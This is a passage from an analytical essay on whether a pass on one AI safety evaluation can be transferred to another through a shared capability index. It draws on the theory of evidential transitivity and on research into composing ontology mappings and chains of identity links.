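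Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an identity that splits the difference in pass rate on Y between models that pass X and models that fail it into three parts. Here the difference is 20% minus 80%, or −0.60. The route through Z contributes the product of its two links' strengths, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The relation between X and Y contributes −0.32 among the high models and another −0.32 among the low models. Support therefore carries over under a still weaker condition, in which one within-group term is negative but the other is large enough to offset it. Even this isn't necessary, since a strong route through Z can outweigh a negative total from the two within-group terms.

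These conditions guarantee only that passing X raises the chance of passing Y, and a regulator would also want to know by how much. Roche's *Transitivity and intransitivity in evidential support* reports Igor Douven's result that, even with screening off, the final probability can fall below a threshold that both links meet. Suppose 80% of the models that pass X are high on Z, 80% of the models high on Z pass Y, and 20% of those low on Z do. Under screening off, 68% of the models that pass X will pass Y. Anyone who requires 75% should therefore reject the transfer, even though both links meet that requirement.

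Ordinary screening off also limits the credit, because passing X can't make passing Y more probable than being high on Z does, whereas under Roche's condition it can. Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate this with haemophilia among Queen Victoria's descendants. Her son Leopold had the disease, his daughter Alice carried the gene, and Alice's son Rupert had the disease. If we know only that Alice was a carrier, Rupert's chance of having haemophilia is one half. If we know only that Leopold had it, Rupert's chance is slightly higher, because Alice might have had the disease too, in which case Rupert would certainly have inherited it.

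Negative links behave differently, which matters for tests of dangerous ability, where a low score is a pass. *Transitivity and partial screening off* points out that disconfirmation isn't transitive under screening off. Suppose passing a virology test makes a high capability index less likely, and a high index makes passing a hacking test less likely. The two negatives multiply to a positive, so passing the virology test makes passing the hacking test more likely. The inference is sound, but it means only that the model is probably too weak to be dangerous in either way.

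### Why the scores move together

We can't tell from the links whether Z screens off one evaluation from the other, so we can argue that it does only from knowledge of what produces the scores. There are three simple possibilities.

**Z is a common cause of X and Y.** If general ability is the only thing that affects results on both tests, then the differences that remain when it is held fixed are unrelated, and the transfer is justified. But a developer that trains specifically for X can raise that score without changing Z or Y, which makes the pass on X misleading.

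A benchmark measures general ability imperfectly, so controlling for it won't remove all of the correlation between two evaluations, even if controlling for general ability would. Suppose chat, agent and index scores each correlate at 0.9 with true ability and are otherwise unrelated. The chat and agent scores then each correlate at 0.81 with the index, and the product of those correlations is 0.66. But the chat and agent scores actually correlate with each other at 0.81. Such noise in the benchmark leaves their residuals positively correlated, so the product is a conservative estimate of their correlation.

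Other common causes are more troublesome. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single general dimension accounted for about half the variation in its data, and that a weaker second dimension mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The second dimension hurts the transfer if X is an agent task and Y is advanced mathematics, but helps it if both are agent tasks, because a Claude model that does well on X will probably do better on Y than its general ability suggests. Epoch AI calls the second dimension only borderline significant, so I wouldn't put much weight on its size.

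The same analysis describes two explanations for the general dimension. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working separately on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. The scores look much the same either way. But in the second case, the common cause is the developers' effort, so the transfer holds only while they keep working on both X and Y.

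**Z is a step between X and Y.** The ability X measures contributes to the ability Z measures, which contributes to the ability Y measures. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) fitted a causal structure to the benchmark scores of more than 1,500 models and found a path from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning. If that is the only path, a good measure of instruction-following would justify transferring credit from a problem-solving test to a mathematics test. If problem-solving also affected mathematics directly, screening off would fail, but Roche's condition would still hold if that effect were positive.

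Reichenbach used the same mathematics whether Z is a step between X and Y or a common cause of both, and in each case the strengths of the links multiply. But the effect of training differs between the two cases. If Z is a step, genuinely improving the ability behind X should improve Y as well.

**Z is a joint effect of X and Y.** This is the structure that doesn't justify the transfer. For example, the safety index described earlier is the sum of unrelated chat and agent scores, so among models with the same total, a higher chat score means a lower agent score. This violates both Shogenji's condition and Roche's.

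Epoch AI notes that its index correlates strongly with nearly all of its component benchmarks, as one would expect of its inputs. Part of each correlation arises simply because the benchmark is included in the index, and that part shrinks as the number of components grows. In a plain average of n unrelated and equally variable tests, each test correlates with the average at 1/√n, which is 0.45 for five tests and 0.16 for 39, the number in Epoch AI's index at the time of its Claudiness analysis. That index isn't a plain average, but the built-in part is probably small. A safety score that averages three or four tests is a much more doubtful reference for transfers between those tests.

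In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed such an index from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The index was a general factor built from those same benchmarks, and it accounted for 90% of the variation. After he removed it, seven of the ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were negative, and all ten averaged −0.24. That average alone isn't evidence of trade-offs between abilities, because removing an index built from five tests forces the average to about −0.25.

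MATH and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had a residual correlation of 0.59, while GSM8K's grade-school problems and GPQA had one of −0.80, so the factor doesn't screen off either pair. However, when benchmarks are this strongly linked to the factor, even a serious failure of screening off lowers the correlation between them only slightly. A factor that explains 90% of the variation correlates with each benchmark at about 0.95 on average, so a residual correlation of −0.80 would lower the correlation between two typical benchmarks from about 0.90 to 0.82.

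Krakauer also repeated the analysis within successive generations of models, removing each generation's general factor. The leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA was 0.92 among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.13 among those released in the following six months. The leftover correlation between GSM8K and GPQA barely changed, from −0.74 to −0.77. These figures are rough because each group had at most eight models, but they suggest that evidence of screening off in one generation may not hold for the next.

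## What happens when approximate mappings between ontologies are joined through a third?

People who maintain medical and library vocabularies often face the same choice as someone deciding whether to credit model F. Two vocabularies are each mapped to a third, and comparing them directly would take a lot of work. Researchers have used software to infer hundreds of thousands of matches through a third vocabulary and have asked experts to judge samples, so we can see how often the inference succeeds.

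Computer scientists call these vocabularies ontologies. An ontology lists a field's concepts with their names and synonyms, and records how the concepts relate, for example that a vertebra is a kind of bone. Separate groups build ontologies for their own purposes, and the same thing often appears in several under different names. A mapping is a statement that a concept in one ontology corresponds to a concept in another.

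*Mapping Composition for Matching Large Life Science Ontologies* (Gross, Hartung and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from anatomy. An ontology of the adult mouse has a concept named "cervical vertebra 1", and the NCI Thesaurus, a vocabulary for cancer research, has one named "C1 Vertebra". Both mean the top bone of the neck, but a program comparing the names could easily miss this. A third ontology, Uberon, calls the bone "atlas" and lists both other names as synonyms, so the program can map each concept to Uberon's and join the two mappings into a composite mapping from the mouse ontology to the NCI Thesaurus.

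Joining mappings through a third ontology saves a great deal of work. Zhang and Bodenreider point out in *Alignment of Multiple Ontologies of Anatomy* that comparing every pair of n ontologies requires n(n − 1)/2 sets of mappings, while using one of them as a reference for the rest requires only n − 1. For five ontologies, that is four sets instead of ten, and for a hundred, it is 99 instead of 4,950.

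### What follows when the relations are exact

Whether we can join two mappings depends first on what relation each one states. Euzenat, in *Algebras of Ontology Alignment Relations* (2008), works this out for concepts treated as sets of things. Any two sets stand in exactly one of five relations: they are equivalent, the first is broader, the first is narrower, they partly overlap, or they are disjoint. A composition table then gives what follows for A and C from the relation of A to B and of B to C. These are some of its entries:

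| A and B | B and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A is equivalent to B | B is equivalent to C | A is equivalent to C |
| A is narrower than B | B is narrower than C | A is narrower than C |
| A is narrower than B | B is broader than C | Nothing (all five relations are possible) |
| A is broader than B | B is narrower than C | A and C are not disjoint |
| A overlaps B | B overlaps C | Nothing |
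| A is disjoint from B | B is disjoint from C | Nothing |

Equivalence is the easy case because combining it with any other relation gives that same relation. In an example from Inants and Euzenat, "serial writer" in one ontology is equivalent to "popular writer" in a second and falls under "successful creator" in a third, so "popular writer" must also fall under "successful creator".

The third row is the one people get wrong. It describes moving up to a broader concept and then down to a narrower one, as from hearts to red cards to diamonds in Roche's example.

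Joining two mappings through a third ontology often narrows down the possible relations between concepts without identifying a single one. Suppose a German ontology's "Stadtgebiet" (urban area) is broader than a French ontology's "Ville" (town), which overlaps an English ontology's "Municipality". Stadtgebiet must then either include Municipality or overlap it, but we can't tell which. Euzenat's method keeps both possibilities. It uses five basic relations, which form 31 such sets of possibilities, and the set containing all five means "I do not know". A larger set makes a weaker claim, so we can be more confident in it. For example, someone might be 80% confident that one concept is narrower than another and 90% confident that it is narrower or equivalent.

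The table applies to evaluations if we treat the models that pass a test as a set. If every model that passes X scores high on the reference benchmark, and every model that scores high on the reference passes Y, then every model that passes X passes Y. This is the second row of the table, or the first if some of the sets are identical. The guarantee doesn't hold if "every" is weakened to "most". Suppose 100 models score high on the reference, and 90 of them pass Y while ten pass X. The ten that pass X could be the same ten that fail Y.

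### Why automatic mappings escape the easy case

Joining mappings would be trivial if they all stated true equivalences, but most are only approximate. Large ontologies have tens or hundreds of thousands of concepts, so people rarely map them by hand. Programs produce most mappings by comparing names, or by checking whether librarians filed the same books under two headings. Both methods measure similarity, even if the program records the result as a match.

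Two concepts that each approximately match a third may not match each other. MeSH, a medical vocabulary, lists "nerve tremor" as a synonym for its concept "tremors", although a nerve tremor is one kind of tremor. A program that matches names would map another ontology's "nerve tremor" to the MeSH concept, and the MeSH concept to a third ontology's "tremors". Joining the two mappings would equate a narrow concept with a broad one.

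The *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (2009), a standard for publishing vocabularies from the web standards body W3C, has a transitive relation for exact matches and a non-transitive one, *skos:closeMatch*, for close matches. Close matches are concepts similar enough to be interchangeable in some search applications. W3C left this relation non-transitive to avoid "compound errors".

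In an experiment reported in *Reducing the Cost of Validating Mapping Compositions by Exploiting Semantic Relationships* (2006), composite mappings were more accurate when the original mappings specified how two concepts were related than when they specified only that the concepts corresponded. Correlations between evaluations are more like mappings that record only a correspondence. A correlation of 0.8 doesn't show whether one test covers part of what the other covers, or whether both tests depend on some third ability.

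### What experts found when they checked

The most useful evidence comes from *Lost in Translation?*, a 2010 study by Tordai, Ghazvinian and colleagues. They joined pairs of existing mappings in three fields and asked human experts to judge samples of the resulting mappings.

The largest collection was BioPortal, a website with 151 biomedical ontologies containing about 2.7 million concepts. A program had produced 575,642 mappings between them by comparing names and synonyms. The cultural-heritage set linked the Getty's Art and Architecture Thesaurus (AAT) to two general dictionaries, WordNet in English and Cornetto in Dutch. The third set linked the subject headings of the Library of Congress (LCSH) to those of the French (Rameau) and German (SWD) national libraries. Its mappings came from books that carried headings from more than one list, and Tordai and colleagues kept only mappings that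 the matching program gave a confidence above 0.7.

The experts classified about 2,350 mappings from BioPortal and 1,000 from the other two sets as exact, close, broader, narrower, related or incorrect. Only exact and close matches counted as correct. Precision is the share of mappings that were correct. Tordai and colleagues didn't try to measure how many the method had missed, because nobody had a complete list of correct mappings.

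One would expect the precision of a composite to be the product of the precisions of its two links. The experts' figures were mostly better than that:

| Composite mappings | Precision of the two links | Product | Precision of the composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioPortal, all | 0.94 and 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| AAT to WordNet, through Cornetto | 0.88 and 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| AAT to Cornetto, through WordNet | 0.82 and 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
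| Cornetto to WordNet, through AAT | 0.88 and 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| LCSH to Rameau, through SWD | 0.54 and 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| SWD to LCSH, through Rameau | 0.72 and 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Rameau to SWD, through LCSH | 0.95 and 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The precision of six of the seven composites exceeded the product, in some cases by a wide margin. For two pairs of library vocabularies, the composite was even more precise than the direct mapping. The direct mapping between SWD and LCSH had a precision of 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the composite through Rameau.

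### How a composite can beat the product

The product rests on two assumptions, that errors in the two links are independent and that any error makes the composite wrong. For strict equivalence, the second is only partly true. If exactly one link is wrong, the composite must be wrong, because A is the same as B and B differs from C, or the other way round. But if both links are wrong, A and C may still be the same:

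$$P(\text{composite right}) = P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{both wrong, but A and C match})$$

Two wrong mappings can combine into a correct one. MeSH loosely treats "nerve tremor" as a synonym for "tremors", so if two other ontologies each have a concept named "nerve tremor", a program will wrongly map both to MeSH's "tremors". Joining those mappings through MeSH then correctly matches "nerve tremor" in one ontology to "nerve tremor" in the other.

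Even so, independent errors can't explain the results. In BioPortal, mappings from a preferred name to a synonym had a precision of 0.76. If the errors in two such links are independent, both links are right 58% of the time and both are wrong 6% of the time. A composite can be right only in those two cases, so composites would have a precision of at most 0.64, but the experts found 0.84. The errors must therefore have tended to occur together, unless the links that formed composites were better than average.

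Both things probably happened. The LCSH to Rameau composites joined links with precisions of 0.54 and 0.72. Even if the errors coincide as often as possible, at least 18% of such pairs must have exactly one wrong link. This caps the composites' precision at 0.82, slightly below the 0.86 that the experts found. Sampling error could explain the gap, but only 146 composites came from 2,334 links on one side and 685 on the other. A German heading with confident matches in both of the other lists is likely to name a common subject with a clear meaning, so its links were probably better than most.

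Coinciding errors make the product too low, as positively correlated residuals do in the running case. We can't detect coinciding errors from the strength of the two links.

Some current software gives a chain of mappings a higher confidence than the product of its links' confidences. *Assembly and reasoning over semantic mappings at scale for biomedical data integration* (Hoyt, Karis and Gyori, 2025) describes a tool that assembled 43.4 million mappings from 127 sources and also infers missing ones. The published formula for the confidence of an inferred mapping takes the probability that at least one of the mappings behind it is right and multiplies it by a scaling factor. Two links of 0.8 therefore get 0.96 before scaling, compared with a product of 0.64. The formula makes sense for separate pieces of evidence that support the same mapping. In a chain, though, one wrong link normally makes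 the inferred mapping wrong, so a user would have to choose a fairly low scaling factor.

### When only the middle concept joins the two ends

The result that matters most for evaluations appears when we split the BioPortal composites by how the names of the two end concepts compare:

| Names of the two end concepts | Precision of the two links | Product | Precision of the composites | Number of composites |
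|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same preferred name, which the middle concept also prefers | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 360,379 |
| Same preferred name, which is a synonym in the middle | 0.76 and 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 70,075 |
| One concept's preferred name is the other's synonym | 0.99 and 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 91,808 |
| Only a synonym in common | 0.76 and 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 27,010 |
| No name in common | 0.76 and 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 50,353 |

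In the first three rows, the composites were almost as precise as direct mappings of the same kind. Concepts with the same preferred name matched correctly 99% of the time, whether the program compared them directly, through two excellent links or through two mediocre ones. The middle ontology made hardly any difference because the names already provided the evidence for a match. These two kinds of composite make up 72% of the BioPortal total, which largely explains the high overall figure of 0.92.

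The middle did contribute in the fourth row. When a program directly matches two concepts that share only a synonym, it is right just 36% of the time. Requiring a third ontology to use that synonym as a preferred name raised this to 60%. (Tordai and colleagues give 0.60, but their other figures imply about 0.75.)

In the last row, the middle concept is the only link between the other two. For example, an ontology of amphibian anatomy has "cranial skeleton" and the Foundational Model of Anatomy, a large ontology of the human body, has "skull". The program connected them only because an ontology of fish anatomy has a concept "cranium" with both names as synonyms. These composites are the most valuable because comparing names directly would never find them, but only 68% were correct.

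The other two fields show the same pattern. In the cultural-heritage set, 134 composites between AAT and WordNet and 110 between AAT and Cornetto joined concepts whose names had little or nothing in common. Some were good, such as "watchmen" and "guard", but Tordai and colleagues put the precision of such composites at 0.56. The library mappings didn't depend on names, so the comparable composites are those between headings that no book in the data linked directly. Their precision was 0.92 for SWD and LCSH, 0.54 for Rameau and SWD, and 0.37 for LCSH and Rameau.

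The highest and lowest of these figures come from very few cases, about 12 correct out of 13 and three out of eight. Across all three pairs of libraries, about 50 of the 86 composites without direct evidence were correct (58%), compared with about 85% of the other 458.

The advantage over the product shrinks for pairs of concepts with different names because, when both links are wrong, the composite is right only by luck. If the concepts share a name, it can be right despite both errors. The composite's precision for differently named pairs therefore depends on how often both links are right together. In BioPortal, this rate was 0.68, still somewhat higher than the 0.58 expected if the links were independent.

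Many of the failures were near misses, such as a composite that joined "blurred vision" to the broader concept "vision abnormal". Counting broader, narrower and related matches as correct raised precision by 14% on average in BioPortal, and by 30% for pairs like the skull example. A composite is therefore noticeably safer for showing that two concepts are related than for treating them as interchangeable. The same is true of credit for an evaluation, where a rough ranking on Y is easier to support than a pass.

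### How much the choice of intermediate matters

Tordai and colleagues measured only precision. Others have also measured recall, the share of all correct mappings that the method finds. Recall depends heavily on which ontology is in the middle.

Zhang and Bodenreider aligned the mouse ontology with the NCI Thesaurus directly and found 715 matches. Aligning them through a reference ontology, the Foundational Model of Anatomy, gave 703, of which 654 were also found directly. The indirect route added 49 matches, mostly because the reference had more synonyms. For instance, it listed both "integumental system" and "integumentary system", which the program hadn't matched directly. The indirect route also missed 61 direct matches, some of them because the reference lacked the concept. For example, all three ontologies included the common, internal and external iliac arteries, but the reference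 had no general concept of an iliac artery.

*Aligning Multiple Anatomical Ontologies through a Reference*, a 2006 follow-up by Zhang and Bodenreider, used each of the three ontologies in turn as the reference. The Foundational Model, with about 71,000 concepts, recovered 91.5% of the direct matches between the other two. The NCI Thesaurus, with 4,410 anatomical concepts, recovered 52.3%, and the mouse ontology, with 2,404, recovered 32.7%. These percentages measure agreement with the direct method, which missed some valid matches.

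How well an intermediate works depends on which concepts it contains as well as how many. Gross and colleagues worked on the same pair, mouse and NCI, but scored their results against a reference list of about 1,500 correct mappings. Of the four intermediates they tried, the two best were UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies for which they count about 88,000 concepts, and Uberon, which had only about 5,000. 80% of the mouse concepts and 48% of the NCI concepts had a mapping to Uberon. For RadLex, a radiology vocabulary about six times as large as Uberon, the figures were 39% and 40%.

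Combining the mappings composed through each of the four intermediate ontologies gave a precision of 92.7% and a recall of 87.8%. When Gross and colleagues kept only mappings found through several of the intermediates, recall fell.

Hartung, Gross and colleagues (2012), in *Effective Mapping Composition for Biomedical Ontologies*, tested ten intermediate ontologies with mappings taken from BioPortal. They scored each by its F-measure, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. The scores ran from 0.76 for Uberon to 0.16 for an ontology of fish anatomy. To predict which intermediates would do well, they counted the concepts in each that were linked to both of the ontologies being matched, and divided by the average size of those two ontologies. Uberon had 1,048 such concepts and the fish ontology had 140. This ratio closely tracked the F-measures.

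The fish ontology scored poorly because it yielded few mappings, most of which were probably right. If each of its 140 shared concepts produced one composite, an F-measure of 0.16 against 1,500 correct mappings implies that about 130 of the 140 were right. By the same calculation, about 92% of Uberon's composites were right. The two sets of composites had similar precision, but the fish ontology's covered about 9% of the correct mappings and Uberon's about 65%.

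Adding more intermediates helped only up to a point. The best combination of three scored 77.4%, slightly above the 75.8% for Uberon alone, but all ten together scored 74.2%. Pooling mappings can't lower recall, so the weaker intermediates must have added enough wrong mappings to outweigh the new correct ones. The choice of three also mattered, as the average combination scored 66.0% and the worst 31.1%.

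### What carries over to evaluations

Two chat refusal tests with similar prompts are like two concepts with the same name. Results would probably transfer between them whatever reference we used, because the tests are alike. Chat refusal and the agent test are closer to "cranial skeleton" and "skull", because the case for crediting model F depends on the capability index that links them. A good record of transfers between similar tests would therefore be weak evidence about transfer between these two, just as the 0.92 for BioPortal as a whole is weak evidence about the pairs with no name in common.

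Poor coverage is also a problem for evaluations, where its consequences are worse. An intermediate ontology with poor coverage mostly leaves results out. If it has no concept for the iliac artery, for example, the software finds no composite mapping and the gap is visible. A poor reference benchmark can produce a misleading result, because we can compute a capability index's correlation with a refusal test and multiply it by another correlation even if the index measures nothing about how a model handles harmful requests.

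These precision figures can't be applied to correlations between evaluations, because a mapping is right or wrong, while a correlation is a matter of degree. A precision of 0.68 means that about two-thirds of many thousands of composite mappings were correct, but a correlation of 0.68 isn't a success rate. The closest equivalent to precision is the share of models credited with passing Y that would actually pass it. An expert can usually check a mapping by reading two definitions, but measuring that share requires models that have taken both tests.

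Mappings and correlations also differ in where the risk comes from. If two mappings both state true equivalences, their composite must be true, so all the risk comes from mistakes in the links, and better links will eventually remove it. But two correlations, even when measured without any error, leave a range of possible correlations between X and Y unless one of the two is perfect.

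## How do errors grow as more links are added, and how are they caught?

A result can pass through more than one intermediate before it reaches the target. A developer might revise a test, for example, so that a pass on the old version reaches the agent test only by way of the new version and a capability index. In the simplest model of such a chain, each link is right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the conclusion. A chain of n links is then right with probability

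$$P(\text{chain right}) = p^n$$

If each link is right 90% of the time, the chain is right 81% of the time with two links, 73% with three and 59% with five. *The Chatty Web* (Aberer, Cudré-Mauroux and Hauswirth, 2003) applies this rule to queries that pass through a network of databases, multiplying by another probability at each step.

Uncertainty about p grows with the length of the chain. SSSOM's *Confidence*, part of the documentation for a standard format for sharing mappings, suggests estimating p by reviewing a random sample of at least 50 to 100 mappings by hand. If 90 out of 100 are right, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. For a chain of five such links, the chance that all five are right could then be anywhere from 38% to 75%.

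### Where the simple model goes wrong

Errors often occur together, as they did in the BioPortal composites. With five links that are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 90% if the errors always coincide and 50% if they never do. The model's estimate of 59% is near the bottom of that range, so it is usually fairly cautious.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose each link carries only a pass or a fail and gets 10% of models wrong, in either direction. A second error then restores the original answer, so the two ends of a five-link chain agree for 66% of models, rather than the 59% expected if errors never cancelled. But as the chain gets longer, agreement still falls towards 50%, which is no better than chance.

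The model overestimates a chain's accuracy when meaning drifts from link to link. If reviewers accept every link, p is 1 and the model predicts a perfect chain of any length, even though the ends may differ greatly in meaning. Lecture slides by Saïs, Pernelle and Symeonidou, in *Knowledge Graph Completion*, give the example of two medicines that are chemically the same but differ in price. Whether they count as the same depends on the purpose, and a chain can join links that people made for different purposes.

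Successive versions of a test could drift in this way. Suppose each version correlates at 0.97 with the one before. After five revisions, the product of the correlations is still 0.86. But if every revision moved the test in the same direction, the angles would add up to about 70 degrees, and the first and last versions would correlate at only 0.34.

### Half a billion identity links

Publishers of open data on the web can use a link called *owl:sameAs* to state that two names refer to exactly the same thing. The relation is transitive by definition, so software can follow a chain of these links to its end and apply every fact about one name to all the others in the chain.

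*Detecting Erroneous Identity Links on the Web Using Network Metrics* (Raad, Beek and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 558.9 million identity links between about 180 million names from a 2015 crawl of the web. An algorithm from *sameAs.cc*, a companion paper by Beek and colleagues, grouped the names into about 49 million sets, each supposedly containing names for the same thing. The largest set contains 177,794 names, including those of Bolivia, Dublin, Coca-Cola and Albert Einstein. Taken literally, this set would mean that the two names in each of nearly 16 billion pairs refer to the same thing.

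Very few wrong links are enough to do this. Another set has 440 names connected with Barack Obama. Two links wrongly equate a name for his presidency with names for the man himself, which joins a group of 78 names, mostly for the presidency and the administration, to the other 362. Those two links are less than 0.03% of the 7,615 links in the set, but 29% of all the pairs of names treated as identical have one name in each group. The share of wrong links is therefore a poor guide to the share of wrong conclusions, because a wrong link between two large groups produces far more of them than one at the edge of the set.

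Estimates of how many links are wrong vary widely. Four of the researchers judged 200 links by hand and could decide on 109, of which 12 (11%) were wrong. They drew equal numbers from five bands of a suspicion score, but 73% of all links are in the two least suspicious bands, where they found no errors. Weighting the bands by size gives a rate of very roughly 4% to 9% for the web as a whole, if the links they couldn't judge are similar to the rest. Saïs and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Halpin and colleagues, who found that 37% of a sample of identity links between books were incorrect. At that rate, a chain of two links would be right about 40% of the time.

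### Following a cycle back to its start

Aberer and colleagues designed a check for networks where nobody has a list of correct answers. Each database in their network has its own field names, and people write translations between pairs of databases. The check works as follows:

1. Database A sends out a query that asks for a project's "title".
2. Each database translates the query into the next one's field names and passes it on.
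3. When the query reaches A again, A compares it with the original.

If the query is still for the title, the translations around the cycle are consistent, which is some evidence that A's first link is correct. If it is now for an acronym, at least one translation is wrong. If a database along the way has no matching field, the result is not evidence either way.

To work out how much more confident A should be, let ε be the error rate of the other links and δ the probability that errors cancel. For a cycle of n links,

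$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{first link right}) = (1-\varepsilon)^{n-1} + \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}\right]\delta$$

$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{first link wrong}) = \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}\right]\delta$$

With three links and both ε and δ at 0.1, the chance of agreement is 83% if A's first link is right and 2% if it is wrong. If A was 90% confident in that link, agreement raises its confidence to 99.7%, and disagreement lowers it to 61%. The link is still probably right after a failed cycle, because the error could be in either of the other two.

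In practice ε and δ are unknown, so Aberer and colleagues average over all possible values, which gives much more cautious results. They asked seven people in their laboratory to each design a format for describing projects and to write translations between the formats. One translation, from A to D, wrongly turned "title" into "acronym". All three cycles that began with this link failed, and its score was 0.26. All five cycles that began with the link from A to B agreed, but that link scored only 0.79 because errors could have cancelled out.

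They then corrected the mistake and introduced a new one in the link between B and D. Two of the five cycles through B now failed, and the score for the link from A to B dropped to 0.69 even though that link was correct. A failed cycle shows an error somewhere, but locating the error takes several overlapping cycles.

### Comparing separate routes

If two chains connect the same two concepts and have no link in common, each can be used to check the other. Raad and colleagues used a suspicion score based on a similar idea. The score is low for a link inside a dense cluster, where many other links connect the same names, and high for a link that is the only one between two clusters. In the largest set, 15 of the 17 links that scored above 0.99 and that they could judge were wrong. Across all sets, only four of ten such links were wrong.

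The score also flags some correct links as errors. In one cluster of the Obama set, a single name was linked to each of the other 161, and those 161 had few links to each other. Correct links there scored 0.9 because no other route could confirm them. A reference benchmark is often in the same position as that central name. If X and Y have known correlations only with Z, the only route between them runs through Z, and there is no second route to check it against.

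SeMRA, a tool Hoyt and colleagues built to infer mappings, looks for every chain of up to five links between two terms and counts each chain as separate evidence. By default it skips any group of more than 100 connected terms, since very large groups probably result from many broader or narrower matches. The largest identity set on the web is far over this limit, so SeMRA would skip it by default.

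Pooling routes as if they were independent exaggerates confidence when they share a link. Suppose two routes share a first link that is right 80% of the time, and each has its own second link that is right 90% of the time. Each route is then right 72% of the time. If the routes were independent, at least one would be right 92% of the time. But both fail when the shared link is wrong, so at least one is right only 79% of the time.

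Hoyt's *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM* describes a newer SSSOM field that lists the mappings from which software inferred another mapping. Readers can use it to see whether two routes share a link, and to find every conclusion that depends on a link later found to be wrong. The list also records whether each mapping is positive or negative. Without that, software could take "A matches B" and "B does not match C" and conclude that A matches C.

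Confidence scores can be misleading. In an example from SSSOM's documentation, a name-matching program gave a confidence of 0.65 to a mapping between Rocky Mountain spotted fever and the vaccine against it. The documentation also advises treating a mapping's confidence as 1 when it has no score. SeMRA's published code treats the scaling factor for a chain as one more piece of evidence instead of multiplying by it. Because the default factor is 1, every inferred chain gets a confidence of 1 by default, however weak its links are. I would ignore these scores unless somebody has compared them with a hand-checked sample.

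### Looking for contradictions

A wrong mapping can also contradict something the ontologies state. Faria, Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Annotating Potential Incoherences in BioPortal Mappings*, looked for such contradictions in 19 pairs of biomedical ontologies. They treated each mapping as a strict equivalence, merged each pair, and used a reasoning program to find concepts that could no longer have any members. For example, one mapping equated a gene with the protein it produces, while another correctly matched that protein across the two ontologies. Together, the two mappings made the gene and the protein the same thing.

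Repair software then finds the smallest groups of mappings that cause each contradiction. One of the two programs removes the mapping that appears in the most groups, and repeats this until no group is left. In one case, 1,636 mappings between an ontology of bone disorders and the NCI Thesaurus had produced 34,341 impossible concepts. Removing 53 of the mappings fixed all of these concepts.

Faria and colleagues found contradictions in 11 of the 19 pairs, and in those pairs the contradictions involved 22% of the mappings on average. But when they checked the removed mappings by hand, fewer than half were wrong (44% for one program and 42% for the other). Some of the others were right but conflicted with a wrong mapping. Including these, mapping errors explained 71% and 62% of the removals. In the remaining cases, every mapping was right and the ontologies disagreed. For example, all the mappings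 between two versions of the Foundational Model of Anatomy were true equivalences, but one version classed some entities as material and the other classed them as immaterial.

The eight pairs without contradictions could still contain wrong mappings. An error causes a contradiction only if an ontology marks two things as distinct, and many ontologies rarely do this. A simpler rule is to assume that one source never has two names for the same thing, so any chain that joins two of its names is suspect. According to Saïs and colleagues, de Melo used this rule in 2013 to remove several hundred thousand identity links automatically. The rule fails when a source contains duplicates, as Hoyt and colleagues found with an ontology of cell lines.

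### Checking a chain of evaluations

Suppose that model F took version 1 of the chat test and that the developer has since replaced it with version 2. The chain to the agent test now has three links, with invented correlations:

| Link | Correlation | Can a cycle check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat test version 1 to version 2 | 0.95 | Yes, by correlating version 1 with the index |
| Chat test version 2 to the capability index | 0.87 | Yes, by the same correlation |
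| Capability index to the agent test | 0.93 | Only with a further measurement of the agent test |

The product is 0.77, compared with 0.81 without the extra link. The guaranteed minimum falls much further, from 0.63 to 0.35.

Many older models probably have both a version 1 score and an index value, so the developer can measure the correlation between them directly and close a cycle. If all three correlations describe the same models, this one must be between 0.67 and 0.98, given the first two links. A measured value of 0.5 would mean that one of the figures is wrong or that they come from different groups of models. A value of 0.83, the product of the two links, would be reassuring but not conclusive, since errors in the two links could have cancelled. This check is needed even though the two versions have the same name, as the anatomy ontologies show.

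It would be a mistake to run the check by using fitted lines to convert F's score from one test to the next and seeing whether it is unchanged once back at the first test. Each prediction moves the score towards the average, so even with perfectly measured links, a score that starts two standard deviations above average would end at about 1.4 standard deviations above.

The link from the index to the agent test isn't part of this cycle. A second capability index could form another cycle that includes it, if enough models have values on both indexes and on the agent test. That would show whether the 0.93 is plausible, but not whether the chat and agent residuals are related. Checking that requires a cycle that includes a direct comparison of the chat and agent tests, which the chain was supposed to make unnecessary.

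## How well does a shared reference predict scores on capability benchmarks?

Capability benchmarks already have the direct comparisons that a chain of evaluations usually lacks. Developers and outside testers have published thousands of scores, and many models have scores on dozens of the same tests. Researchers can therefore hide a known score, predict it from the others and measure the error. The typical error is about five percentage points, which is good for a prediction made without running the test, but some errors are much larger.

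### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's capability index, the reference in the running case, uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed to compare models that had never taken the same test. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

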